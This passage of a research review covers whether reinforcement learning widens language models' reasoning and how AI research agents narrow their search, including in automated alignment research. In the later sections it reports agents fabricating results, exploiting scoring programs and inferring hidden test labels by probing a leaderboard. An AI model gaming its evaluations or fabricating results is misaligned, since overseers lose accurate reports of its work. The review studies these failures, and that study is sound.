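where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever a is greater than b. With s = 1%, a = 90% and b = 10%, about 92% of the right answers come from flawed reasoning, and each earns the same reward as a sound one. Training still favors sound reasoning, because flawed solutions usually fail. Their average advantage is about −0.03, compared with +2.5 for sound ones.

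The theorem treats all sound solutions as one class, so it doesn't rule out a common sound argument displacing a rare one. It also assumes groups large enough to estimate the averages well, but at s = 1% most groups of eight contain no sound solution.

The measurements depend on a judge that rarely detected a wrong number in the steps when Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo audited it. Such a judge could score the trained model higher only because its solutions are more polished. Wen and colleagues checked cases by hand and found base-model answers that rested on bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues also read solutions by hand and usually found at least one that was sound. These findings are compatible, since a model can guess often and still reason correctly once in a thousand attempts, but they don't show how many problems the base model can solve with sound reasoning and how many it only guesses.

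### More than sharpening

In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) tested whether RLVR does more than sharpen the base model's distribution. They trained models of 3 and 4 billion parameters with the same reinforcement learning code, once with correct answers as the reward and once with the base model's log-likelihood.

Rewarding likelihood helped at first, but accuracy later collapsed. One 3-billion-parameter model peaked at 63.5% on MATH500 and fell to 19.6% by the end of training. The main cause was again that likelihood is biased toward short texts. When the researchers left the end-of-text token out of the likelihood, the final score was 60.0%. Rewarding correct answers gave a final score of 66.9%, with no collapse.

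The gap was wider on harder competition problems. Beam search and power sampling did worse than ordinary sampling with the 4-billion-parameter model, while training on correct answers did better than every form of sharpening. A checker adds information that likelihood doesn't provide, which matters most when the model's most likely answer is wrong.

These results are for single attempts, so they don't show what happened to rare solutions. They also don't contradict Yue and colleagues. In the worked example, rewarding correct answers is far more useful than sharpening, but both only redistribute probability among the same 51 routes.

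### Combining old skills

Shifting probability among individual steps can still produce whole solutions that the base model would almost never write. Suppose a problem takes six steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.1. It solves the problem once in a million attempts, so its pass@1,024 is 0.1%. On problems that need only two of these steps, it succeeds 1% of the time, often enough for training to reinforce those steps. If this training raises the probability of each step to 0.9, the model solves the six-step problem 53% of the time, even though it never solved it in training.

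In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model single made-up functions that transform strings of text, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to apply one after another. The model could then apply combinations it hadn't seen, including chains longer than those in training. The ability also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic skills. Training on the same data by predicting the next token had none of these effects.

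*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of ordinary mathematics problems, joined so that the second needed the answer to the first, and then tested the models on problems joined in threes. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after training on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. These are average accuracies, and chaining problems is a rather mechanical way to combine them, but the gains were large and appeared at all four model sizes tested.

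*OMEGA* (2025) reached a less favorable result. Its models learned individual mathematical skills well, often scoring above 69%, but almost always failed on problems that required two of them together. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a new kind of strategy. The training data may explain the difference, since *OMEGA* left out every example that needed both skills, whereas the two other studies rewarded combinations. Reinforcement learning seems to teach models to combine skills when the training problems require it, and much less when they don't.

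The structure of a combination of skills also affects whether a model learns it. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and drew each solution as a tree of operations. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers and with tree shapes they hadn't practiced. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and stayed unreliable on some lopsided shapes. A single pass@k score would average over these shapes.

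### Counting strategies

Trees of operations are one way to tell strategies apart. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) instead controls the strategies themselves. Its task is arithmetic with relabeled numbers, and two methods work on each problem. A model can carry out the given operations in order, which suits problems that ask for a result, or start from the result and undo them, which suits problems that ask for an unknown starting value.

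Before reinforcement learning, the researchers taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model one method or both. They then trained it on longer problems of both kinds.

| Methods taught beforehand | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Forward only | about 60% |
| Backward only | about 50% |
| Both | 95% or more |

The model that knew both methods learned which to use for each problem. Models that knew only one got better at it but didn't find the other, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies in any run.

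They also trained the model on a mixture in which 90% of the problems suited the forward method. Backward reasoning fell from about half of the solutions to about a tenth, in line with the mixture, but the model still used it where it worked best, and accuracy stayed near-perfect. A strategy can therefore become much less common without any loss of ability, so falling variety does not necessarily mean lost solutions.

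In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) did find new strategies. They trained a small model from scratch on strings of letters and rules for rewriting them, so they knew everything it had seen. One rule might shorten "ae" to "c" and another "bc" to "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens. Solving the harder problems one rule at a time would exceed that limit.

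The model could get around the limit by inventing shortcuts, such as going from "bae" directly to "a", which combines the two rules above. Software could check whether each shortcut followed from the rules, but the reward depended on the format and the final letter, so answers with invalid shortcuts could also be rewarded.

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems, and none of the 32 hardest, with 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved problems at the hardest levels with 16 attempts per problem. Early gains came from applying single rules more reliably. Shortcuts that combined rules began to spread only after about 5,000 training iterations and became more common than single rules after about 12,500. By the end of training, most of the shortcuts the model used were ones it had found earlier and kept.

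Fine-tuning on the model's own successful solutions improved performance faster than GRPO at first but then stalled. It trained the model to reproduce everything in a successful solution, including invalid shortcuts that happened to do no harm. GRPO also learns from failures, by comparing them with successes. If a shortcut appears in one of two successful solutions and five of six failed ones, GRPO makes it less likely because its rate is lower among the successes, whereas fine-tuning on successes would reinforce it.

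A repeat of the experiment used a 4-billion-parameter language model and logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved circuits that needed a shortcut, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterward, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, and every success used at least one valid shortcut. It also used a shortcut that training had never shown or required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits.

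This is the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can add strategies, because the researchers knew what the model had learned beforehand and checked each step. However, the strategies are modest because they compress known steps. The problems are hard only because of the token limit, and a model with more tokens could solve them one rule at a time. The effect also depended on the earlier training, since models that had rarely seen several shortening steps in a row never reliably developed shortcuts.

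Shortcuts appear slowly, which may also help explain why studies of long training disagree. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), about 86% of the measured change in a model's internal features occurred in the first 50 steps and mostly concerned formatting, while a modest gain in reasoning built up more slowly. Reinforcement learning fixed 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter base model got wrong with greedy decoding. These solutions weren't rare, because the base model solved all 29 problems within 64 samples, and 23.5% of its single samples were already correct. Wen and colleagues cite another model whose pass@k improved for k up to 1,024, with a persistent lead on a programming benchmark. A model has more to learn from long training on tasks that reward new combinations than from twenty passes through the same 7,500 problems, which mainly make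 it repeat itself.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

All the experiments above used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most used problems with known answers. In October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from a much more capable, unreleased model. The model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026).

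One result is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation methods is as hard as solving the hardest problems in NP. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The proof has a Lean version, so neither a lucky answer nor a lenient judge can explain the success.

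This refutes the claim that language models can only reproduce arguments from the literature they learned from, and any version of the sharpening account that predicts a trained model can't produce a new strategy on a hard problem. Moshkovitz's judgment is about the main idea of the proof, which makes it more relevant here than any pass@k score.

The model's construction doesn't show whether reinforcement learning widened what it could solve. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained the model, so outsiders can't tell how much came from reinforcement learning and how much from a larger base model, better data or longer search, since a single prompt can start a great deal of computation. If the base model could find the same construction once in 1,000 attempts, reinforcement learning made a rare idea easier to reach. If the base model couldn't find it in any practical number of attempts, later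 training probably did more than change how often the model produced complete solutions already within its reach.

The successes are also weak evidence about whether training removed any correct solutions. A construction that is new to mathematics may be one the model was likely to write, so finding it doesn't show that the model can still produce solutions that were rare for it. The roughly 3,600 problems without reported progress don't show that training lost anything either, since the base model might have failed on them too.

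A fair comparison would run the model from before reinforcement learning on the same 4,000 problems, with the same total computation, and have Lean check formal proofs from both versions. The earlier model would first need some fine-tuning in how to write long formal proofs, or it would fail because of formatting. Problems that only one version solved would be possible gains or losses from reinforcement learning, and researchers would need repeated runs to distinguish them from chance.

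## Narrowing in AI systems that do research

OpenAI chose the problems for its mathematics model. A research agent, a language model with tools for writing and running code, often gets only a broad goal and must decide what to try. Each experiment takes time and money, so the agent can test only some of the ideas it could propose, and it may never test an unusual one.

### The research loop

Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, set out the agent's task formally. An idea x is a short text with a hypothesis and a plan for experiments. The agent turns it into a program g(x), and a scoring program v measures the result, so the idea's score is f(x) = v(g(x)). If testing an idea costs c(x) and the budget is N, the agent has to pick ideas x₁, …, xₙ that

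maximize max f(xᵢ), subject to c(x₁) + … + c(xₙ) ≤ N.

Only the best score counts. A failed idea uses up part of the budget but doesn't lower the final result, so an agent often has good reason to try ideas that are unlikely to work.

A typical agent works in a loop:

1. The model proposes ideas and adds them to a pool.
2. The system ranks the pool and picks a few ideas to test.
3. The agent writes code for each one and runs it, and the scoring program measures the result.
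4. The system keeps the best versions and stores scores and lessons in a memory.
5. The model reads the memory and proposes again.

Simple loops skip the ranking. Autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, tries one change to the code at a time and keeps it only if the score improves (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026, *FML-bench*).

The experiment in step 3 brings in outside information, but familiarity can affect the other steps. The pool may lack ideas that the model rarely proposes. A model that ranks ideas before testing may have the biases of model judges described earlier. The memory can reinforce both effects, depending on how the system uses it. *OR-Agent* (2026), for example, can draw almost uniformly from past solutions or mostly from the best ones.

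These effects can compound. Suppose 5% of proposed ideas take an unusual approach, the ranking makes those ideas half as likely as others to be selected for testing, and each new round of proposals has the same mix as the ideas just tested. The unusual share falls to 2.6% after one round and 0.3% after four, even if the unusual ideas score as well as the rest.

A narrow set of ideas doesn't by itself show that an agent discarded valid ones. The model may never have proposed the missing ideas, and many of them may be bad. To show that the agent discarded valid ideas, researchers have to test ideas it didn't pursue, or make it search more widely and see whether the results improve.

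### Proposals that stay close to the literature

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, studied the research ideas that AI systems propose before any experiments are run. They grouped papers from three machine learning conferences into 19 research areas by shared references, then drew 2,140 sets of five related papers. Four systems, ranging from a single prompt to a discussion between simulated researchers, used the titles and abstracts in each set to propose an idea. Running each system with six open models produced 37,802 valid ideas. All the prompts asked for novelty, and one asked for ideas "unlike anything seen before."

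Tang and Yang compared texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction. The table compares the AI ideas with human papers from the same areas. The human papers in the last row are follow-on work, meaning later papers that cite at least two of the five starting papers.

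| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity within a research area | 0.82–0.84 | 0.77 |
| Average distance from the center of the area | 0.091 | 0.121 |
| Average similarity to the starting papers | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Ideas from different models were nearly as similar to one another as ideas from the same model, so using several models would add little variety. In a revised version, Tang and Yang extended the study to 219,655 ideas in 12 fields. The AI ideas were again less broad than human papers (0.554 against 0.599) and less distant from the starting papers than human follow-on work (0.322 against 0.410).

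The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The human researchers could read far more than five abstracts, spend months on an idea and change it when results came in. Many AI ideas also shared a source, because 2,140 sets of five drawn from 1,035 papers use each paper about ten times on average. People who had only the same five abstracts might also have stayed close to them.

Embeddings reflect style as well as content. In the machine learning study, AI ideas and human papers from the same area had an average similarity of 0.73 to 0.75. If the AI ideas were simply a tight cluster in the middle of the human papers, the average would be about 0.80, the geometric mean of the average similarities within each group (0.83 and 0.77). The two groups therefore differ systematically, but the similarity scores can't show whether the difference is in subject or writing style.

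Tang and Yang also compared the content of each idea with its starting papers. The research question closely matched one in the starting papers for 85.1% of the ideas, and the technical methods closely matched for 62.6%. They conclude that the models mostly recombine methods within existing questions. That may be right, but human follow-on papers also take up questions from the work they cite, so the 85.1% should be compared with the same figure for human papers.

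Tang and Yang's evidence on quality is indirect. Published papers that closely resembled the AI ideas averaged 50.4 citations, compared with 54.9 for papers from the same area and year. They didn't test the ideas experimentally, so the study shows that the proposals were concentrated, but it doesn't show that the systems rejected anything valuable.

### Hypotheses that models leave out

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, found a more favorable result on variety. They gave 26 language models the scientific puzzles from 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and asked for hypotheses. Then 6,749 scientists who had written the preprints rated hypotheses about their own puzzles.

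In Bao and colleagues' study, models that answer directly proposed hypotheses similar to one another, but reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, proposed hypotheses as diverse as the human authors'. The difference from Tang and Yang's result may come from the task or from the models, since Tang and Yang's models had at most 35 billion parameters. Bao and colleagues gave each model a specific puzzle, so the study didn't test whether models would choose a narrower range of puzzles.

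Even the reasoning models rarely proposed null hypotheses, which Bao and colleagues define as predictions that an expected effect is absent, for example that a drug doesn't affect survival. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed a null, no model did. Access to web search didn't fix the problem. One likely cause is that journals publish few null results, so models see few in training. Training models to please users is a less convincing explanation, because base models didn't consistently propose more nulls than models with that training.

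This gap is easy to miss when diversity is measured with embeddings. "The drug affects survival" and "the drug doesn't affect survival" differ only by a negation, so their embeddings tend to be close. A set of AI-generated hypotheses can therefore be as spread out in embedding space as the human ones and still lack nearly all the null hypotheses.

Having scientists pick the ideas would not remove the preference for familiar ones. In a statistical model of which hypotheses scientists would pursue, the estimated probability of being true had a coefficient of 0.31, compared with 0.12 for novelty. The scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. These are stated preferences rather than choices of actual projects, and favoring likely ideas is often sensible when experiments are expensive. But a person choosing from an agent's proposals may narrow the range of ideas further.

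Another problem with automated ranking is that no model judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the experts' ratings. The judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own (6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash), although the experts' ratings don't support this. Bao and colleagues also tested standard measures of novelty, including distance between embeddings, on pairs of hypotheses. All of them did only about as well as chance at identifying the hypothesis that the expert considered more novel. Embeddings may still show that one set of thousands of ideas is more concentrated than another, but they are a poor way to decide whether a particular idea is new.

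A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the experts' ratings did much better than the existing judges. An agent could use such a model to rank ideas, but if developers set it to favor ideas that scientists think are probably true, it would learn the scientists' caution too.

### Whether variety improves results

In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) tested whether variety leads to better results. They analyzed about 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine learning competitions in which agents can earn medals by matching high human scores. Each agent began with up to five drafts of a solution. The researchers measured variety by the entropy of the types of model the agent planned to train,

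H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of drafts that use type i. Five drafts of the same type have an entropy of 0. Three decision-tree drafts and two neural networks give 0.97 bits, and five different types give 2.32.

Agents with more varied drafts won more medals. But the agents fell into two clusters: those built on stronger language models used an average of 3.5 types in their first five drafts, and those built on weaker models used 2.8. A stronger model may both know more approaches and write better code, so the correlation doesn't show that variety causes success.

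The researchers therefore ran an experiment with one language model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 of the competitions. They normally told the agents to vary their solutions, and to make the first draft simple and the later ones more complex. In the low-variety condition, they removed these instructions and asked for similar ideas. The share of competitions in which an agent used at most two types of model rose from 40% to 70%. The share of attempts that earned a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points for one agent design and 8.4 for another.

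This is better evidence than the correlation, but the low-variety agents were also no longer told to move from simple to complex drafts, so some of the drop may come from that change. Variety should still help. If an approach suits a competition 30% of the time, five drafts that share it will mostly succeed or fail together, while five unrelated approaches with the same odds would have an 83% chance of including at least one that works.

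Zou and colleagues found no such benefit. They compared six agents on 18 machine learning research tasks, giving each agent the same language model, the same code editor and 100 experiments per run. Autoresearch, the simple loop that tries one change at a time, improved the starting code by an average of 0.192 on a normalized scale. The AI Scientist v2, which explores a tree of possible solutions, improved it by 0.193. The number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried was not significantly associated with its final score. Agents that moved far from the starting code in a few consistent directions did better. OpenEvolve, which maintained several populations of programs, tried the most distinct solutions but stayed closest to the starting code.

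The two studies measured variety at different stages. An agent on MLE-bench starts from scratch, and a poor first choice of approach can waste the whole run. Zou and colleagues gave their agents working code to improve, and on many tasks small changes often helped, so the agents had less reason to try different approaches. Autoresearch stalled on tasks where most changes failed, and broader search did better on those tasks.

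Choi and colleagues also argue, on theoretical grounds, that trying more directions becomes more valuable when only a few of many plausible ones are competitive. If half the directions are competitive, trying five finds at least one 97% of the time, and trying more adds little. If only 5% are competitive, trying five finds at least one 23% of the time, and trying twenty does so 64% of the time.

An agent can't predict these percentages in advance, but it can detect when progress stops. Zou and colleagues built an agent that begins like Autoresearch and explores several branches once it stalls. It beat the other six agents on average. However, the researchers designed it after seeing those agents' results, so it still needs to be tested on new tasks.

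### Different code, the same kind of change

An agent can appear to explore widely because it keeps rewriting different parts of a program. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed Autoresearch-style loops for up to 500 rounds on four tasks: pretraining a small language model, teaching a model to follow instructions, training a model on grade-school mathematics, and improving a program that writes prompts. In most experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the edits.

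The text of the accepted edits stayed about as varied as at the start, but their purposes became less varied. The researchers summarized each edit's purpose in a sentence and grouped similar sentences, and the number of active groups fell by 50% to 70%. On the instruction task, the entropy of the edits across nine broad categories fell from 1.76 to 1.18 nats, equivalent to going from 5.8 equally common categories to 3.3. The edits also came to resemble published research more closely, though He, Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the model was copying.

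This narrowing would be harmless if the agent had found the best kinds of edit. To check, the researchers measured gains on related tests that the agent never saw. They also ran a simple control that drew edits at random from ideas the model had listed at the start, and a version of the loop designed to keep the edits diverse. In each cell of the table, the first number is the gain on the score the loop optimized, and the second is the gain on the unseen tests, calculated from the reported averages.

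| Task | Standard loop | Random edits | Loop with diversity controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (drop in loss) | 0.142 / 0.058 | 0.073 / 0.057 | 0.139 / 0.108 |
| Following instructions (points) | 8.9 / 4.1 | 4.1 / 3.3 | 8.8 / 7.0 |
| Mathematics (points) | 11.7 / 4.4 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 11.5 / 8.5 |
| Prompt program (points) | 9.4 / 4.6 | 5.0 / 4.0 | 9.3 / 7.6 |

After 300 rounds, the standard loop had improved its own score about twice as much as random edits had, but its gains on the other tests were only slightly larger. Most of the agent's gain from adapting to its results didn't carry over to those tests.

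Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 barely changed this. The diversity controls instead act on the purpose of each edit:

- **Rare categories get more weight.** The model writes several candidate edits in each round, and the software weights each candidate by 1/p, where p is its category's share of the last 20 accepted edits. A candidate from a category with a 5% share gets ten times the weight of one from a category with a 50% share.
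- **Repeats get rejected.** The software drops a candidate if its description closely resembles any of the last 200 accepted edits.
- **A second test can undo progress.** Every ten rounds, the software checks the program on a separate test. If the loop's own score has improved much more than the separate one, it goes back to an earlier version.

The third control uses results from the tests that produced the second numbers in the table, so the new loop has an advantage on those numbers. He, Zhang and colleagues therefore scored every method on further tests that no part of the loop used. On average, 41% of the standard loop's gain carried over to these tests, compared with 74% of the gain with all the controls. The first two controls use no outside information, but they alone raised the share to 67% and reduced the gain on the loop's own score by only 1.4%.

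This is among the best evidence that narrowing makes a research loop less effective. The same model with the same number of experiments made more lasting progress when it had to vary its ideas. Part of the improvement may come from blocking edits that exploited the loop's own score, rather than from finding better ideas. The trained models were small, and each result is based on three to five runs.

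### Giving up on ambitious ideas

An agent can also propose varied ideas and then abandon the promising ones too soon. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use and more money for computing. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results and rejected both.

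The agents' main weakness was how they tested and dropped hypotheses. The graders found the first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But each agent tested its most ambitious hypotheses first, on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the tests failed. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no such detector could exist. It had about 110 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different approach.

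Small tests reject many good ideas. If a test would detect a real effect only 30% of the time, it rejects a correct hypothesis 70% of the time. Repeating the test on new data and accepting the hypothesis if either test succeeds would cut this to 49%, but would also produce more false alarms. Both agents could have run larger or repeated tests, because each finished with more than half of its model budget unused.

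The agents had other models review their drafts, and their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. In response, the agents mostly added caveats and made weaker claims, and they didn't start over. One of the graders, David Africa, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them. Both agents ended up emphasizing negative results, even though models rarely propose null hypotheses. They mostly fell back on these results after small experiments had failed, whereas a researcher who predicts a null result in advance can design an experiment large enough to test it.

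A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also ran experiments that were too small on the detection question. Unlike the first model, it spent most of its budget trying out hypotheses and left little to test the best one thoroughly. So the pattern wasn't specific to one model, but two questions are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and the agents had to submit a paper even if they had nothing good to report. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. The study also doesn't establish whether any of the abandoned hypotheses was correct, so it is evidence that the agents rejected ideas poorly, but not that they missed a particular discovery.

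*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports a related problem in a single long run, where the agent avoided risk after failures. It suggests requiring the agent to try a new mechanism at fixed intervals, however low the agent estimates its chance of working, and occasionally combining two ideas that had failed separately. These proposals are untested, but they would encourage an agent to return to ideas that a small test had ruled out.

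### Search designed to stay broad

Many methods for broad search keep a promising but weak solution from competing directly with the current best. The MAP-Elites algorithm divides solutions into cells according to features such as the type of model or the size of the program. It keeps the best solution in each cell, so a new solution only has to beat the one already in its cell. Suppose a familiar approach scores 80 and the first version of an unusual one scores 60. A loop that keeps only the best version would drop the unusual approach. MAP-Elites would keep it if it were the best in its cell, and the agent could later improve it, perhaps to 85.

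This works only if the cells separate different ideas. An archive that sorted programs by their text could fill up with rewordings of the same change, as the results of He, Zhang and colleagues suggest. Cells based on the purpose of a change would be more useful, but someone has to choose the categories, and a new idea may not fit any of them.

Another approach is to maintain separate populations of solutions, often called islands, which improve independently and exchange solutions only occasionally. This keeps one early success from taking over the whole search, but each population gets only part of the budget. OpenEvolve works this way, and its poor reach in the comparison by Zou and colleagues suggests that islands don't guarantee bold changes.

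Developers can also make the model's proposals more varied. In *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026), the model lists several possible next steps with a probability for each, and the software samples one instead of always taking the first. An idea listed at 5% in every round has a 79% chance of being tested at least once in 30 rounds, whereas it would never be tested if the software always chose a higher-ranked idea. *IDEAgent* (2026) searches for quality and diversity together, because optimizing only for quality tends to produce near-duplicates, and optimizing only for diversity tends to produce trivial and unsound ideas.

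*AutoDiscovery* (2025) goes further and rewards surprise. Bayesian surprise measures how much evidence changes a belief, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the updated belief from the original one. For a hypothesis that is either true or false, this is

q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

where p is the probability before the experiment and q the probability after it. If a model gives a hypothesis a 10% chance of being true and an experiment raises this to 90%, the surprise is 2.5 bits. If the model starts at 90% and ends at 99%, the surprise is only 0.1 bits. Selecting by likelihood would favor the second hypothesis, while a search for surprise favors the first.

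A search for surprise would also help with null results. If a model is 90% sure that an effect exists and the experiment lowers this to 10%, the surprise is again 2.5 bits, so finding that an expected effect is missing earns as much reward as finding an unexpected one. *AutoDiscovery* combines this reward with tree search. On 21 real datasets, it made more surprising discoveries than the methods it was compared with, and its measure of surprise agreed well with people's judgments in a human study. But the measure depends on what the model believed beforehand, so a result that specialists already know can count as a surprise. A faulty experiment can also produce a large change in belief, so the results need careful checks.

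### The tradeoff between novelty and quality

*Heuresis* (2026) compares several of these approaches directly, testing six strategies in three areas of machine learning: pretraining language models, reinforcement learning, and making a model forget selected information. One strategy is greedy and builds on the best results so far. Two, MAP-Elites and Go-Explore, keep archives of varied solutions, one uses islands, and two actively look for new directions. Across all six, the agents completed 3,222 runs that were scored for quality, diversity and novelty.

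The strategy affected where ideas fell on these three scales, but no strategy produced ideas that were both more novel and as good as the best familiar ones. No idea earned the rating "Original", and only a few had as little as "Minor Similarity" to earlier work. Only one of these few ranked in the top ten for quality across all strategies and areas. An agent aiming for the best immediate score would therefore usually have done better with a known recipe.

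Lower scores don't mean that the novel ideas were wrong. Researchers have spent years refining the familiar recipes, while a new mechanism may need many adjustments before it performs well. A search that judges it by its early scores will underestimate it. But most novel ideas in machine learning probably fail, and the study provides little evidence that its agents had found valuable ones. "Novel" here also means different from published work, so the results don't show how often the strategies preserved correct ideas that were rare for the model but well known to researchers.

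The agents sometimes cheated as well. *Heuresis* reports 40 confirmed fabrications in 1,628 scored runs, or about 2.5%. A broad search can be especially vulnerable because a fabricated result with the highest score in a rarely visited cell of an archive has few competitors. It can stay there for a long time, and the agent may build later ideas on it. Choi and colleagues try to prevent this by checking each program before its score enters the memory. Their system discards results that exploit the scoring program, and if the code implements a different idea from the one proposed, it assigns the score to the idea the agent tested. Without the second check, a coding mistake could make a good idea look like a failure, and the ranking might then steer the agent away from it.

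## Automated safety research

AI companies now use research agents on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Solutions to some alignment problems can be scored, so an agent can try an unusual idea and see whether it works. Other problems require someone to judge an argument, such as one that a set of tests is enough to show that a model is safe. If such an argument is mistaken and nobody raises the right objection, experiments may not expose the mistake.

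### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Anthropic's agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, a problem where results can be scored. A strong model learns from labels provided by a weaker model, which stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main task, models predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong model 4 billion.

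The score is the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w),

where w is the teacher's accuracy, s is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and c is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a student at 64.6% would have a PGR of 0.23 and one at 79.4% would have a PGR of 0.97.

In a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The agents had an advantage because they could invent new methods, while the researchers only tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could pick methods that happened to suit the test data. Some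 agents worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the entries in which they found cheating.

Each of the nine agents started with a different, deliberately vague direction. According to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, this was meant to keep them from pursuing nearly identical ideas. For example, one agent was directed to use tools for inspecting a model's internals, and another to reweight the training data. A second team of nine had no assigned directions. Its agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, such as self-training, and scored a little under 0.69, almost three times the human score.

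To track the narrowing, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, then calculated the entropy of the families the agents were pursuing at each moment. Entropy collapsed quickly in the team without directions but not in the team with them. With only one team of each kind, chance may explain part of the gap in the final scores. Still, the same model found better methods when outside directions kept the agents on different approaches.

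Asking Claude for varied ideas in advance worked less well. In preliminary runs, it wrote a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began, but a few directions dominated. More sampling, checking and debate reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

Humans might not have kept the good ideas either, since agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. One method, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fit the way the strong model internally groups similar examples. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe this method as alien, though they could still understand it.

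The agents' best method also worked on two other tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging computer programs. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on programs. Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, and the half-point gain was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report gives its PGR as 0.78, so the best method may not have been tested in production. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they elicited the larger model's preferences poorly. They also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

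### Variety across ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used similar agents to try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). For each behavior, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing a forum and a leaderboard. They had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train a small model with each method they proposed.

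The researchers measured each failure with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if a method fails to improve the score on even one benchmark. The researchers rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. For each of the ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw.

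In an appendix, the researchers measured how varied the agents' ideas were. For each failure, they listed seven to ten families of methods from the literature and assigned every proposed method to one of them. They calculated the entropy of the families within a sliding window of 41 methods and divided it by log₂ m, where m is the number of families. The result, called evenness, ranges from 0, when all 41 methods belong to one family, to 1, when every family is equally common. With eight families, an evenness of 0.5 corresponds to an entropy of 1.5 bits, the same as an equal mix of about 2.8 families.

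Average evenness stayed near 0.5 and drifted down slightly. Most of the ten searches converged on a single mechanism partway through. The exceptions were privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and hallucination (here, making claims that a source doesn't support). For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Both follow the dominant approach in the literature.

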